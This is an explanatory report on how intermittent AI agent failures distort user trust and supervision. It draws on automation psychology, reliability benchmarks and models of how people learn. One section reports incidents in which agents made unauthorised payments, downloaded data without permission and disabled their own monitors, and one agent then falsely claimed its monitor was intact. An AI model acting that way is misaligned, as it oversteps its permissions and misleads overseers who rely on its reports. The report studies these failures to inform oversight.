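# How intermittent AI agent failures distort user trust and supervision

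## Trust, reliance and what counts as an intermittent failure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself, such as editing files or making purchases. Its reliability is the share of cases in which it does the task correctly, and its failure rate is the share in which it does not. An agent that usually succeeds is difficult to supervise because its errors are uncommon and hard to predict. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in autopilots, ships and factories long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

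In an invented but ordinary example, a bookkeeper at a small firm has an agent process the supplier invoices every Friday. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment. In the first weeks she checks every payment against its invoice. Everything is right, so she starts checking only the totals, and by the second month she releases the batch after a glance at the summary. In the ninth week a supplier sends a large credit note, which records money it owes the firm. The agent mistakes the note for an invoice and pays it, and the summary looks the same as usual. She finds out when the supplier's statement arrives, and from then on she makes all payments by hand, including the routine ones that the agent had never got wrong.

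People give similar accounts of how they gradually stop checking an AI's work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom had checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Fortune (2026) reported a serious error that occurred while Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete, and it erased the live site's database, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his cloud provider and later wrote that he had over-relied on the agent by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end.

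### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude or belief that the system will do the job. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), add that the attitude matters only where the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output, or leaving the system to work, without checking.

According to Lee and See, people form beliefs about a system from what they have seen and heard of it, and those beliefs shape their trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes their intention to rely on the system, but they act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because they lack time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

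An AI agent is already running, so the effort mostly lies in checking it rather than using it. Because checking takes time, a busy user can end up relying on the agent without trusting it any more than before. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who admitted to paying less attention when rushed, even if quality suffered, and another who would not use AI output directly for important tasks. Neither described a change of opinion about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same point about AI advice in general, noting that someone may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it.

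Checking also doesn't have to fall as trust rises, although much research has assumed that it does. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) disputes this assumption, citing two findings that are hard to reconcile. In some settings people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's, while in others they abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still does better than people. A stable attitude is unlikely to produce both results, and the striking errors people have seen recently probably explain part of the difference. If a bookkeeper rates her trust in an agent at six out of seven, a researcher therefore can't infer much about whether she opened the invoices.

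### How people supervise an agent

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe human oversight as monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. They stress that an agent's user is usually also its overseer, and has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while pursuing their own goal.

- **Approving steps.** The agent stops before an action and asks permission. Claude Code originally did this by default before running a command or changing a file. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineers concede that the constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
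- **Watching.** The user follows the agent's actions and stated reasoning as they appear, often faster than anyone can read them.
- **Interrupting.** The user halts or redirects a run in progress, which requires that the user, or some alarm, has noticed something wrong.
- **Reviewing the result.** The user looks at the finished work. The self-driving company Nuro, for instance, leaves research agents running overnight and has the completed code changes ready for review by morning.

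Users move between these forms as they gain experience. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a study by Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible, but users for whom the agent failed badly may have quit before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting than users in general.

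The default has since moved the same way. In August 2026 the company began to replace step-by-step approval, for most individual and team subscriptions, with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users had until then approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The contrast suggests that the same users can be passive in one form of supervision and critical in another, although the 97% does not by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

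Reliance on an agent therefore comes in degrees. A user may approve every command without checking it and still read the plan closely. A user may also be busy without supervising anything. One interviewee in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mainly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked.

### Misuse, disuse and complacency

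The standard terms for the two ways of getting reliance wrong, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, who worked on aviation and other automation. Misuse is relying on a system where it is not good enough, and disuse is rejecting or neglecting a system where it would have helped. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) matches these to overreliance and underreliance, the terms now common in AI research, and stresses that overreliance is an action, not a feeling.

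Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The bookkeeper makes both errors within a few months, misuse before the credit note and disuse after it. A failure does not always push people that far. After an AI system cited an article that did not exist, one interviewee kept using such systems and took the error as a reminder to verify more.

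Complacency is a form of misuse in which a person monitors an automated system less than its failures warrant, and so misses failures. It describes how a person behaves with a particular system, and a trusting temperament predicts it poorly. Lee and See cite an experiment on automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

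To remedy misuse and disuse, they propose that trust should match the system's capability. Trust that exceeds what the system can do leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. Trust is calibrated when a user's belief about the system's reliability matches its actual reliability.

Calibrated trust alone does little to help a user catch intermittent failures. If an agent handles 98 of every 100 invoices correctly and a bookkeeper believes exactly that, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she still doesn't know which two invoices to check. Raees and Papangelis set a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate when a person accepts each correct output and rejects each incorrect one. Lee and See account for this with a further requirement called specificity, which means that a user's trust differs between a system's functions, or follows its capability as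 conditions change, instead of being one general judgment. Whether users can form such trust depends a good deal on how the system fails.

### What makes a failure intermittent

An intermittent failure occurs in a system that mostly works, at a moment the user cannot easily foresee. This definition depends on what the user can know, and it is wider than the engineering one in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004), which starts from the fault, meaning the underlying cause. The paper calls a fault solid if engineers can reliably trigger it again and intermittent if it comes and goes, as with a brief hardware disturbance or a software defect that only a rare combination of conditions sets off. The difference may not matter to a user. A solid fault that produces the same wrong payment every time surprises a bookkeeper as much as a random one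 if the bookkeeper cannot know what triggers it.

Three properties of failures bear on how well people cope with them: how often they occur, how regular they are, and how noticeable they are. The list adapts one from Parasuraman and Riley, who named the reliability of automation, its consistency, and the saliency of the indicators that show its state among the factors that affect monitoring. Salience here refers to the failure itself, that is, how noticeable and striking it is to the user. A coding agent that stops with an error message has failed in a salient way. The mistaken payment was a silent failure, a wrong result that looks finished and triggers no error message or failed check. (Avižienis et al. use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no output at all. Their nearest equivalent to the sense used here is an "unsignaled" failure.)

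### Three meanings of "consistent"

Frequency and salience are fairly easy to understand. Regularity is more confusing because writers use "consistent" and "predictable" for at least three separate properties, and an agent can have any one without the other two.

A *constant rate* is a failure rate that stays the same over time, even if individual failures are unpredictable. For example, an agent might get one invoice in ten wrong every week, at random. A bookkeeper can forecast the number of errors in next week's batch quite well, but she can't tell from an invoice whether the agent will get it wrong. If she runs a failed invoice again, it will probably come out right.

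*Repeatability* is whether an agent gets the same result when it runs the same task again. An agent that misread every invoice whose file contained a certain invisible character, and no others, would be perfectly repeatable. But if such files arrived in bursts, its failure rate would vary from week to week, and a bookkeeper who couldn't see the character couldn't tell which invoices it would misread.

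Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure repeatability by giving an agent the same task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents that are both right 90% of the time would rank equally on accuracy but can differ on this score. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.8², or 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1.

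A *recognisable failure pattern* ties failures to conditions that a user can learn and notice beforehand. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent gets handwritten invoices wrong half the time and printed ones almost never. Its overall failure rate varies with the share of handwritten invoices, and a second run on the same handwritten invoice may go either way, but the bookkeeper still knows which invoices to check. A pattern that only the agent's developers can find in their logs does not help her do this until somebody tells her about it.

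Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in another sense, to mean whether the agent's own stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Users could rely on that confidence in place of a pattern in the failures if it had discrimination, the ability to separate cases that will succeed from those that will fail. Calibration alone is not enough. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every invoice and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which invoices to check.

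They also hold, as a principle from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power, that predictable failures are better than rarer, unpredictable ones. This is a maxim of engineering practice, not a finding about users, and it may not hold for people supervising AI agents. The bookkeeper might have to choose between an agent that gets two invoices in a hundred wrong, anywhere in the pile, and one that gets eight wrong, all of them handwritten. The second makes four times as many errors, but she could in principle catch every one by checking only the handwritten invoices. Whether she would be better off with it depends on whether she learns the pattern, keeps checking once she has learned it, and recognises a wrong payment when she looks at one.

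## How AI agents fail

Whether the bookkeeper can learn which invoices to check depends on how agents fail, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had agents repeat each task and looked at the pattern of results as well as the average. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and issuing refunds or changing bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

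Each agent attempted every task five times. For models with an adjustable temperature, the team set it to zero to minimize randomness in word choice. The results still varied from run to run, partly because the servers running the models don't always do their arithmetic in the same order.

### Five runs of the same task

Rabanser and colleagues call the repeatability score from the previous section, (2*p* − 1)², outcome consistency. It is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of runs succeed. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half of the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An earlier version of the paper estimated the variance in a way that gave a score of zero to any task with both successes and failures, so its consistency figures are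 not comparable with the current ones.

Five runs also show the difference between the previous section's two agents, which are both right 90% of the time. The repeatable agent always fails the same tasks, while the random one may fail any of them.

| | Repeatable agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Succeeds in all of five runs | 90% of tasks | 59% of tasks |
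| Succeeds in at least one of five runs | 90% of tasks | 99.999% of tasks |

The 59% is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times. A developer who counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works would prefer the random agent, while a bookkeeper who needs the same job done every Friday would probably not. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts, which is closer to what she needs. (Over only five runs the random agent's measured consistency would average about 0.71, not 0.64, because a run of five successes is common even for an agent that fails one time in ten.)

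Real agents fall between the two. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of results from the same team, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The team calls this low, and it is low for an unattended system. But the most accurate agent in the table succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.85. If it failed at random, with the same chance on every task, it would score about 0.49 over five runs. Most of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it fails repeatedly. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent in the table succeeds 17% of the time and scores 0.80.

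The evaluation organisation METR found a similar mixture in software work. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Users may still be unable to tell the groups apart beforehand. A task an agent always fails may look just like one it always completes, and small differences in wording can change the result. When Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction, some models did noticeably worse on the reworded versions, although most coped well with deliberately broken tools. If someone writes "end my plan" one week and "cancel my subscription" the next, a failure caused by the change in wording may look random to them.

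More capable models have not always been more reliable. Princeton researchers found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. They also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall on the GAIA benchmark.

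Those two and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest models in the table, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so the exact scores may not carry over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried these two newer models and four others on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. That is evidence that current models still fall short on ordinary office work, but it doesn't show whether they fall short in the same places each time.

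### What an agent's confidence is worth

A user who can't see a pattern in the failures might still ask the agent how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked this after each task and scored the answers in three ways.

**Calibration** measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The team groups tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The score is 1 minus that average, or 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*)·|*y* − *c*|, where *N* is the total number of tasks, *n* is the number in a group, *c* is the group's average confidence and *y* is the share of its tasks that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if its success rate matches its stated confidence at every level, such as succeeding on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence.

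**Discrimination** measures how often the agent was more confident about a successful task than a failed one, across all pairs of one success and one failure. A score of 1 means the agent was more confident about every success than about any failure, and guessing would score 0.5.

**The Brier score** combines the two. For each task, the team squares the difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of these squares, or 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)².

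A combined score can hide an agent's discrimination, or how well its confidence separates errors from correct answers, which is what a supervisor most needs to know. If an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 invoices and gets 90 right, its Brier score is 0.91 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its confidence doesn't help a bookkeeper find the errors. If it instead reports 100% on 80 invoices, all correct, and 50% on the other 20, half of them wrong, its Brier score rises only to 0.95. But its discrimination rises from chance level to about 0.94, and the bookkeeper can find all ten errors by checking 20 invoices instead of 100.

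Agents today are closer to the less useful case. Calibration has improved a great deal, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. In the Princeton table, it ranges from 0.36 for the weakest agent to 0.93 for the best, while discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent ties for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, so its confidence separates its successes from its failures barely better than chance. Discrimination has generally improved in recent models on structured customer service tasks, but on GAIA's open-ended assignments it has not improved overall and has worsened in some of the latest models.

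These scores are based on the confidence the agent reported after it finished. A warning before the work begins would be more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a task, but it requires a different measurement.

### Random and systematic error

The contrast between the repeatable agent and the random one has a more general form in statistics. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how widely its answers scatter around that average:

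error = bias² + variance

They then calculate the share of the error that comes from variance. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means its mistakes vary randomly from one attempt to the next.

If an agent succeeds at a pass-or-fail task with probability *p*, its average squared error is 1 − *p*. Of this, (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so the random share of the error is *p*. The random agent's errors are therefore 90% random, and the repeatable agent's are entirely systematic. For the most accurate agent in the Princeton table, accuracy and outcome consistency together imply a random share of roughly a quarter.

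Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is random and found that this share grew the longer the model reasoned or the more actions it took. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, and in most tests collected at least 30 answers to each question. Some questions were multiple choice, on science and general knowledge. To test the models as agents, they used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in which automatic tests check each repair. They give no single figure for the random share because it differs between models. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's random share started high and rose slowly, while o3-mini's started lowest and rose fastest.

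Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend, even though models reason longer about harder questions. The researchers compared attempts at the same question and found that those of above-median length were considerably more random than the rest, though they scored about as well. They suggest that small deviations accumulate over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them, but they did not test any mechanism.

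Larger Qwen3 models made more systematic errors on easy questions and more random ones on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. All of these models are far weaker than today's, so the direction of the length effect is probably a better guide than any particular level. A high share of random errors isn't necessarily bad. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on a pass-or-fail task makes far fewer errors, but a larger share of them is random.

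Random errors, unlike systematic ones, can also be reduced by trying again. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. Retrying is much less useful to an agent that has already sent a payment, because later attempts can't undo the first.

An earlier paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024), found that newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families did better overall but still failed on some questions that people considered simple. They also often gave a wrong answer where older models would have avoided answering. As a result, there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely skip checking the answers.

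The models in that study answered single questions and came before the reasoning models and agents that people use now. Accuracy has risen a great deal since, and recent models state their confidence much more accurately. But how hard a task is for people is still a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's software tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI hardly changed with length. A user who accepts the two-minute jobs unchecked and checks the half-hour ones would be relying on a difference in difficulty that barely exists for the agent.

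### What a 27-hour time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much agents can do. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's results that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

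The 27 hours measure the difficulty of the work, and an agent usually finishes a task much faster than a person would. At that difficulty, the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed, so a failure should surprise nobody and a sensible user would check everything. Intermittent failures happen on shorter tasks, where the agent nearly always succeeds, and the 50% figure gives very little information about those.

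One can try to estimate an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, from its 50% horizon. METR's curve is logistic, so the log odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises. If, for illustration, an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, about five and a half hours, the same curve would put its 99% horizon at only about eight minutes.

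Eight minutes is too unreliable to use as an estimate. It falls in the range where Fithian found that task length barely predicts difficulty, so the straight line is least reliable there. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for related reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. If an agent's true success rate is 99%, two broken tasks in a set of 100 would triple its apparent failure rate. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar growth trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown that way.

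Even the published horizons are uncertain. In an analysis of its earlier task set, METR (2026) noted that errors in the estimates of human working time probably make the 80% horizons too short and, for the most capable models, the 50% horizons too long. One correction would shorten those 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Work inside companies may be harder for agents than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap probably reflects differences in how people define and score the tasks as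 well as in what the agents can do. Still, it is a reason not to assume that agents will match their benchmark horizons in company work.

As agents' time horizons rise, users encounter rare failures in longer jobs. An agent that used to get 19 in 20 ten-minute jobs right may later do as well on jobs that would take a person an afternoon. The user sees the same failure rate, but each result takes longer to check, and the user has fewer results from which to learn what goes wrong. If Hägele and colleagues' findings hold for newer models, the errors in those longer jobs will also be less repeatable.

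### Rare failures with serious consequences

The rarest failures hardly show up in benchmarks. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes to a booking or a failure to verify a customer's identity. The most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were uncommon. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation in every model. The judging model can also make mistakes, but a more basic limit is that 26 tasks with five runs each give only 130 attempts. An action that an agent takes once in a thousand attempts would have about one chance in eight of appearing in that sample.

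*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents in its incident reports by mid-October 2026. In June, during a test, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Another model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader for the download task did not consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of the responses correct.

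People were also slow to notice the failures. All four cases that OpenAI added that week had happened in June, but the company didn't learn of three of them until August or September. These failures happened inside a leading AI developer, whose staff had access to the agents' written reasoning. An ordinary customer would usually have much less information for detecting a failure.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases from early October, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely told the user that it had left its monitor in place, which made the failure silent for anyone relying on the agent's account. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that both agents were doing internal coding jobs.

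All of these cases arose in OpenAI's research, testing or internal use, so they are not a sample of what happens to customers. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely record exposure, such as the number of tasks or hours over which the incidents occurred. Without that record, readers can't tell whether nineteen cases came from a thousand runs, which would be alarming, or from a billion, which would be remarkably few. A company will also find more cases if it searches its logs more thoroughly.

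The reports are better evidence about whether a supervisor could have predicted the failures. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI had already found several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which suggests that the behaviour has a recurring trigger. The company has said that the cause may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Without one, its engineers can't predict which coding jobs need closer supervision.

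## How people judge reliability from experience

Most users of an AI agent have no incident reports or repeated test runs to consult, so they judge its reliability mainly from the jobs it has done for them. If the agent rarely fails, those jobs provide little evidence of how often it fails.

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *f*, independently of other tasks, and users notice every failure. The chance that a user has seen no failure after *n* tasks is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, 61% of users have seen no failure after 50 tasks, and 37% have seen none after 100. The table shows this chance for other failure rates.

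| Failure rate | After 20 tasks | After 50 | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets one task in 17 wrong still has about one chance in 20 of completing 50 tasks without an error.

At a 1% failure rate, the 39% of users who have seen a failure within 50 tasks get the impression that the agent fails more often than it does. One failure in 50 tasks is a rate of 2%, twice the true figure, and about 9% of users have seen two or more. The average across all users is correct, but most users' records understate the failure rate and the rest overstate it. People who drew sensible conclusions from their own records would still disagree about the same agent.

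Unnoticed failures make an agent's record look better than it is. If a bookkeeper never discovers a mistaken payment, she remembers it as a success. An agent that gets four invoices in a hundred wrong will seem 99% reliable to someone who notices only a quarter of its errors.

### Rare events in repeated choices

Besides relying on small samples, people also seem to give rare events too little weight after seeing them. In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (Barron and Erev, 2003), participants chose repeatedly between unlabelled buttons and learned what each one paid only from the results. They tended to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their frequency warranted, which psychologists call underweighting. When people choose from stated probabilities, they usually err the other way and give small chances too much weight.

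*Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the probabilities of a gamble with people who had to learn them by sampling outcomes. In one problem, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the probabilities and 28% of those who sampled. The samplers typically drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option, and in seven draws there is a 48% chance that the large loss never appears.

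Supervising an agent involves a similar choice. Checking a result always takes a little time, while skipping the check carries a small chance of a large loss. A manager who has read that the agent fails once in a hundred tasks might insist on checks that a user who has had 50 good results thinks are pointless. More experience might not make them agree, because Barron and Erev found that people underweighted a rare outcome even after seeing it many times. Still, both experiments used small stakes and simple payoffs, and someone who handles a firm's money may well be more careful.

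### How an estimate changes with each result

Psychologists have several models of how people revise an estimate as results come in. The simplest widely used one is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The term in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the surprise moves the estimate. If a user with a learning rate of 0.1 thinks an agent is 99% reliable, one failure lowers the estimate to 0.99 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.99), or 0.891. Each success then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so it takes 13 successes for the estimate to rise back above 0.97 and 23 to reach 0.99.

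The delta rule in effect averages past results, giving the most weight to recent ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest seven results carry more than half of the weight. If an agent is 99% reliable, the user's estimates average 0.99 over a long period, but a failure has almost no effect on them after a few dozen successes. The user is therefore slightly overconfident about four-fifths of the time, with an estimate that is above 0.99 and often practically 1. For a short while after each failure, the user is much too pessimistic.

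A Bayesian learner who assumes that the agent never changes would behave differently. This learner gives every past result the same weight and estimates reliability as

(*p* + successes) / (*p* + *q* + all results)

where *p* and *q* express how good the learner expected the agent to be, and how firmly, before seeing any results. With *p* and *q* both set to 1, 98 successes and no failures give an estimate of 0.99. One failure lowers it only to 0.98, and it takes another 99 successes to undo the loss. Such a learner is hard to beat if the failure rate is constant. But if an update makes the agent worse, the long good record keeps the estimate too high for a long time.

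In a two-speed version of the delta rule, the person keeps two estimates, one with a low learning rate and one with a high rate, and normally relies on the slow one. If the gap between them exceeds a threshold, the person takes this as a sign that something has changed and switches to the fast one until the gap closes.

In an illustrative case, the slow rate is 0.03, the fast rate is 0.35, the threshold is 0.31, and both estimates start at 0.99. A single failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.96 and the fast one to 0.64. The gap is just over the threshold, so the person's opinion switches to the fast estimate and drops to 0.64. The next success brings the gap below the threshold, and the person's opinion returns to 0.96. If both estimates had started at 0.90, the opinion would switch after two failures in a row but not after one. In this model, one failure can lower a user's opinion more if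 they expect near-perfection than if they expect occasional errors.

### An aid that gets better and worse without warning

The illustrative values above are close to values fitted to real people in one group of experiments. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had participants sort ships on a screen into six types with the help of an automated aid. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these data together with a third experiment by the same team, for a total of 240 students.

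For each ship, participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it. They then saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned who had been right. Finally they moved a slider to show how likely the aid was to be correct about the next ship. The aid's reliability changed without warning:

- **Switching.** Over 160 ships, the aid alternated between 95% and 55% reliability every 40 ships. Some participants started with the good spell and some with the bad one, and a comparison group had a steady 75%.
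- **A temporary drop.** The aid was 90% reliable for 40 ships, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80. Participants had heard at the start that its past reliability was 90%.
- **A single change.** The aid began at 90% or 60% for 40 ships and was then 75% reliable for the other 80.

On average, people's estimates lagged behind the aid's true reliability and never quite caught up. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had been through a bad spell with the aid underestimated it after it became reliable again. People were more inclined to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than they were, but after a bad spell their acceptance followed their estimates less closely. Users' stated opinions of an agent may therefore predict their reliance on it least well just after it has performed badly.

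The most recent result also strongly affected participants' estimates, although it should not have. The experimenters had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each small block of ships, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right, but participants still lowered their estimates after one. This habit may be more useful outside the laboratory, where an agent that has just failed because of a bad update or a broken connection will probably fail again.

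Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each person's series of estimates, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed rule scored best in seven of the eight experimental conditions. The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but it couldn't reproduce both the sharp reaction to the latest result and the slow drift over dozens of ships. Across conditions, the fitted slow rates averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, and the fast rates between 0.11 and 0.44. The Bayesian model did poorly because it gives no extra weight to recent results.

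Those are group results, and individuals varied a great deal. For 83% of participants, one of the models fitted clearly better than the others. Among these people, the two-speed rule fitted best for 17% to 48%, depending on the condition, and the Bayesian model for at most 9%. Another 9% to 37% fitted a model in which people keep their estimate until they decide it is "broken" and then replace it. Between 7% and 47% showed no sign of learning, and this share was highest in the condition where reliability dropped only from 90% to 70% and then recovered. Some of these students may not have been trying, which will sometimes be true of an agent's users too.

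The participants' task was in some ways easier than supervising an agent. They had only one task and learned the correct answer after every ship, whereas an agent's user is often busy with something else and may never find out. Other features of the set-up may have distorted the estimates. The slider returned to 50% before each judgement, which could have pulled answers towards the middle, though the two-speed rule still fitted best when the researchers allowed for a general bias of this kind. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the type of ship, so participants had no pattern to learn.

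### Too little confidence and too much

Differences in reliability explain much of the apparent conflict between underestimating an aid and giving rare failures too little weight. The ship experiments mostly used aids that were right between 55% and 95% of the time. At 75%, an aid fails once every four ships on average, so everyone sees many failures and the last one is always fresh in memory. At 99%, failures are a hundred tasks apart on average, so most users judge the agent after a long run of successes.

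A learner who weights recent results heavily will therefore be pessimistic more often with the 75% aid than with the 99% agent. But this weighting can't fully explain consistent underestimation, because an ordinary delta rule gives estimates that are correct on average at any constant reliability. There must be another cause, such as low initial expectations, anchoring on the slider's starting point, or lasting memory of a run of failures.

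The two bodies of research also gave participants different tasks. The students in the ship experiments estimated a probability, while the people pressing buttons in Barron and Erev's study chose between options. Someone could overestimate an agent's failure rate at 3% and still act as if it never failed. No condition in the ship experiments had a reliability above 95%, so applying their results to a 99% reliable agent is an extrapolation. It is plausible because the probability of a record without failures does not depend on how people learn from it.

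### Noticing that a system has got worse

Researchers distinguish the calibration of a user's estimate, or how closely it matches the system's true reliability, from its sensitivity, or whether it rises and falls with that reliability. Participants in the ship experiments were sensitive but imperfectly calibrated. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined both for an automated decision aid, varying how much experience people had with it and how noticeable its errors were.

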